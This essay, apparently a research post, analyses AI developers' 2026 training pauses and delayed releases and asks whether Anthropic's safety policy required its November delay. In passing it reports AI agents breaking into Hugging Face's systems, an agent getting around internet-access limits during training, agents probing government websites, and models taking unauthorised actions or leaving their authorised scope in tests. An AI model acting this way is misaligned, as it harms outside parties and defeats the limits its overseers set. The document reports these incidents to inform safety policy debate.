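Anthropic has less freedom in this case, because it must keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do.

The positions reverse if the rival's model can automate AI research. Neither of Anthropic's duties to delay then applies, and Anthropic doesn't have to announce anything or show that continuing adds little risk. If OpenAI's model had crossed the Critical threshold for self-improvement, OpenAI would have to either stop until it had specified adequate safeguards or confirm that the rival was careless, meet all three conditions and tell the public.

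## What happened when developers delayed models in 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI held back models or stopped training at least six times in 2026. Neither company appears to have justified any of these delays by its lead over competitors. Three followed security incidents, and Anthropic announced the latest one on 30 November, when OpenAI and Google had almost caught up with it.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

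In April, Anthropic let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, mainly because of the model's skill at hacking. This delayed a release, not development. Most customers waited about two months for Anthropic's next major model, Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June. Anthropic seemed to lead in hacking ability at first, but OpenAI released a model with similar ability on 23 April.

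The lead clause couldn't have required the restriction, because hacking ability doesn't count towards the automated R&D threshold and Anthropic didn't claim to have met that threshold until November.

Amodei later listed the Mythos delay among the decisions that show Anthropic's commitment to its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. With Mythos, for example, Anthropic might have faced lawsuits or government action if customers had used the model for large attacks, so self-interest as well as caution may have favoured the delay.

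### Two pauses after the summer's security incidents

In August, OpenAI began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In July, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI wanted stronger safeguards before it continued. OpenAI was at or near the front of the field at the time. Six days after letting the large run go ahead, it began to release GPT-6 Astra, which put it about seven weeks ahead of Anthropic on Epoch AI's index.

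OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a similar halt when a model crosses a Critical threshold. But OpenAI didn't designate Astra Critical until 1 September, after the large run had gone ahead, so the framework doesn't seem to have required OpenAI to stop in August.

Anthropic revealed its own pause on 31 August. It stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) specifies that the pause covered its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models learn by trial and error. Anthropic paused them because of two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test. Anthropic was among the leading developers, and fell slightly behind OpenAI in released models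 when GPT-6 Astra came out. It did not yet claim to have a highly capable model, so the lead clause didn't apply.

This pause in Anthropic's riskiest training seems to have delayed the company little. The Indian Express reports that METR found Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October.

### OpenAI's September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

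In late September, OpenAI began a much broader pause, stopping most training and testing of its most capable models and no longer letting them use tools such as web browsers. It set no end date and said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

News reports differ on why OpenAI paused training. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an incident on 20 September in which an agent got around limits on its internet access during training (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents involving US government websites (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). OpenAI led Epoch AI's index at the time, but it made the restart depend on its own safeguards, not on its competitors. It doesn't seem to have cited a clause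 in its framework.

The pause has probably ended, at least in part. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and it almost certainly had to test the model and let it use tools to prepare it for customers. A day later, OpenAI described the safety reviews that a model must now pass before moving to the next stage. But it doesn't seem to have announced when training resumed, and some training could still be on hold. If the pause lasted until shortly before the release, it took up to about eight weeks.

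OpenAI also cancelled the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). There is no sign that OpenAI released it later, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed within about a month of the planned date. OpenAI still led in released models when the news came out, and the Reuters report doesn't mention a framework clause. Unlike the other OpenAI delays, this one came from a test result, so the company acted before customers could encounter the problem.

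### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

In November, Anthropic announced that it was postponing the pretraining of its next model and stopping the general release of new frontier models. It continues to sell its existing models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it had released about three weeks before the announcement. Smaller-scale research inside the company also continues, according to Mynavi News.

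Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. The hold on releases has no announced end date, but Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a news article, reports that it will last until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse.

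Amodei said Anthropic delayed training because it wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the full paragraph. Amodei added that the delay was not caused by a safety or security incident, or by a credible concern about one. In the August and September pauses, by contrast, the companies were responding to things that had already gone wrong.

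Anthropic is using the time partly to protect its model weights. Mathur reports that it has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing other companies' software with its own. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which Amodei considers typical of what AI tools are now uncovering across the industry. Fixing so many issues is evidence of hard work on security, but it also means that Anthropic was already training powerful models on systems with many weaknesses.

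For alignment, Anthropic is improving its training environments and the data it uses for pretraining. Before using a significant new algorithm in training, it now also assesses whether the algorithm would make a model less safe or harder to monitor. These changes are a good reason to delay the start of pretraining in particular, because they are much harder to make once a run is under way.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. They make up about 2 percent of its roughly 5,300 employees, but probably a much larger share of the people who make its models more capable. The reassignments could matter more than the six-week delay, because these people can continue their safety work after pretraining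 begins.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period for new models. After it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to improve the capabilities of later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). During that time, researchers can use the model for security, alignment and safety work if Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. The company may lengthen the wait, and its CEO, Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

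The wait should set Anthropic back by much less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If they work at 1.5 times their unaided speed with the previous model and 2 times their unaided speed with the new one, then in 14 days with the previous model they would do 21 days of unaided research instead of 28. With the new model, they could make up the missing 7 days of research in 3.5 days.

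The real setback could be larger. Employees reported a 12-fold productivity gain from Anthropic's most capable internal model, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. If research also went twice as fast with the newer model, a 14-day wait would set Anthropic back by 7 days. That estimate is probably too high, since productivity gains don't translate fully into faster progress.

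Two weeks is also a short time to examine a model, which is the purpose of the wait. METR took about two months to review one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier, so it could use a model immediately if it judged the improvement too small to count.

### Did the lead clause require the November delay?

Anthropic doesn't seem to have linked the delay to the lead clause. In the paragraph announcing the delay, Amodei doesn't mention the clause or the RSP, or claim that Anthropic is ahead. Earlier in the essay, he presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards voluntarily following the legislation he proposes, which the company hopes "to formalize over time". Lotz and Mathur also describe the delay as a proactive choice, and neither reports a connection to the clause.

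The first condition of the clause may have held anyway. On 10 November, Anthropic had declared that the automated R&D threshold was met, based partly on what it expected from future models. The model it had planned to start pretraining that month could easily have been one of them. But as Zinner notes, the filing doesn't identify those models, so Anthropic could still have denied that it would "imminently" have a highly capable model.

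The second condition, clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, almost certainly wasn't met. OpenAI had matched Anthropic's best released model on Epoch AI's index on 17 November. Amodei's argument that six weeks is a substantial delay also depends on US companies rarely being more than a few months apart. If he is right about that, Anthropic could have had clear evidence only if "soon" meant within weeks. Anthropic's unreleased models may have been further ahead than its released ones, but it couldn't see its rivals' unreleased models. Freedom Bunker also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". The claim was vague and came from an interested party, but it made Google harder to rule out.

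The terms of the delay also differ from those of the lead clause, which would have required Anthropic to wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. In November, Anthropic promised only to wait until it was satisfied with its progress, which could be a much lower standard. But the clause would have let Anthropic resume once it lost its lead, and Amodei's announcement includes no such exception. If Google or OpenAI pulled ahead in December, Anthropic would have to give a new reason for restarting early.

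The November delay is therefore poor evidence that the lead clause works. It more strongly suggests that a developer can delay without such a clause and while its rivals are equally advanced. The closest match in the RSP is April's sentence about considering a pause in other cases, but there is no sign that it prompted the delay.

The RSP may still have contributed indirectly. In a statement in ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on Anthropic's position under the RSP on 5 November, as well as new steps to strengthen safety and security. Measuring Anthropic's models against a threshold may have persuaded its leaders to be more careful with the next training run, even if no rule required them to wait. The report could help settle this if it explains how the company reached its decision.

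Anthropic's leaders wanted this delay, so it doesn't show that the company can do without a binding clause. A commitment matters most when a developer's leaders would rather continue, and none of the six delays in 2026 clearly tested a commitment in that situation.

The delay weakens one argument behind the 2026 rewrite, that a developer pausing alone would lose its ability to do safety research. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace, but the only step Anthropic took on alone was to admit outside evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that letting others watch is not slowing down. Eleven weeks later, Anthropic was delaying alone. Its leaders evidently thought it could delay for at least six weeks without a clear lead and keep that ability, though a pause of a year or more could still do the harm they feared.

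### What rivals and investors did

Competitors released new models during the weeks when Anthropic had planned to start pretraining. Between mid-October and 18 November, Google released four Gemini 4 models, the last of them Gemini 4 Neon, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. These releases came before Anthropic's announcement, so they don't show how either company responded to it. Neither has shown any sign so far of matching the delay.

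The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported the call for a voluntary slowdown in Amodei's September essay, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. Supporting a joint slowdown doesn't commit a company to slowing down when only one competitor has.

Some critics in November objected more to the proposed laws than to the delay. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that large developers would write rules that kept smaller ones out.

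Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on the day it announced the pause, WPXI reports. The company had been listed for 11 days. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, its valuation had reached $2 trillion on the first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion, so the rise was worth roughly $200 billion.

Investors may have bought Anthropic's shares because Amodei's essay suggested that its models were very powerful, rather than because they liked the delay. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day after he wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own and that Claude had sped up the work. One day's trading in a newly listed company isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. It does show that a short delay needn't frighten investors, whose reaction had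 seemed a serious obstacle to any pause by a listed company.

Scripps News reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially, but there doesn't seem to be a public estimate of the commercial cost. Much of it would come later, because Anthropic had strong new models on sale in November and customers had little reason to leave at once. Anthropic could lose customers in 2027 if its next model arrives six weeks late and a rival's is better in the meantime.

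### Was it a real delay?

A commenter, Archimedes, asked under StanislavKrym's post whether the delay was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be ready to shift its time and computing power to their later training, which would make the delay part of a normal cycle.

METR's findings are consistent with the delay being fake. Anthropic completed three unreleased models between July and October, so its staff had plenty to improve and study. But those dates also suggest that a gap until January is unusual. If the last of these models was finished in mid-October, starting the next one in mid-November would have left a gap of about a month, while starting in mid-January leaves a gap of three. For the delay to be fake, Anthropic would have to have invented the November date. Outsiders can't check that date, though the evaluators now working inside the company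 might be able to.

Other commenters thought a fake delay was unlikely. Jacob Young expected someone to expose the company if it used the announcement as cover for racing ahead, because many employees would know, including the more than 100 who are changing jobs. Afterimage argued that Anthropic would be sacrificing its reputation for a very small gain, and would be tempted to do so only if superintelligence was months away. These are good reasons to believe that Anthropic postponed the run, but weaker evidence about why it did so.

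The measures also have commercial benefits. Better security protects Anthropic's trade secrets as well as the public, and a company that asks for laws to slow everyone down looks more credible if it has slowed down first. Amodei has acknowledged that people could find ulterior motives for each of the costly decisions he lists. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it, and sometimes doesn't. The motive matters less for judging the risk than whether Anthropic would still wait if the commercial benefits disappeared, and nobody can tell that from a delay that had both safety and commercial benefits.

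Critics can also argue that six weeks is too short to matter, and the effective delay may be even shorter. Because research continues, Anthropic can use better algorithms when it starts in January. In the RSP's example of normal progress, half comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power. At that rate, six weeks of algorithmic research would make up about three weeks of total progress, so the postponed model would arrive six weeks late but be only about three weeks behind where Anthropic would otherwise have been. Moving researchers to safety work should reduce this catch-up, and extra computing power would increase it.

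In the race between companies, however, six weeks is a long time. It is half of a three-month lead, and in that time the best score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 1.6 points, more than the gap between the leading companies on it in November. Six weeks could also be a significant part of the time left for safety work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, which would make six weeks about a ninth of the remaining time. That forecast could easily be wrong, but if superintelligence is further away, developers would also have more time for further delays.

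Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, defended Anthropic for not stopping longer. In his illustration, AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and 60 percent if a competitor does. Stopping alone would therefore make a good outcome less likely. The argument depends on the gap between those two numbers, which he made up, and on the assumption that a less careful company would take Anthropic's place. It also supports a delay short enough to keep Anthropic competitive, which is roughly what the company chose.

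The safety benefit of the delay will depend on what Anthropic does with the time. A secure computing cluster finished in December would protect every later model, but an inconclusive six-week study would not reduce the risk. Amodei's announcement doesn't specify what progress would be enough, so if pretraining begins in January, outsiders won't be able to tell whether Anthropic has reached its higher standard or has just decided to go ahead.
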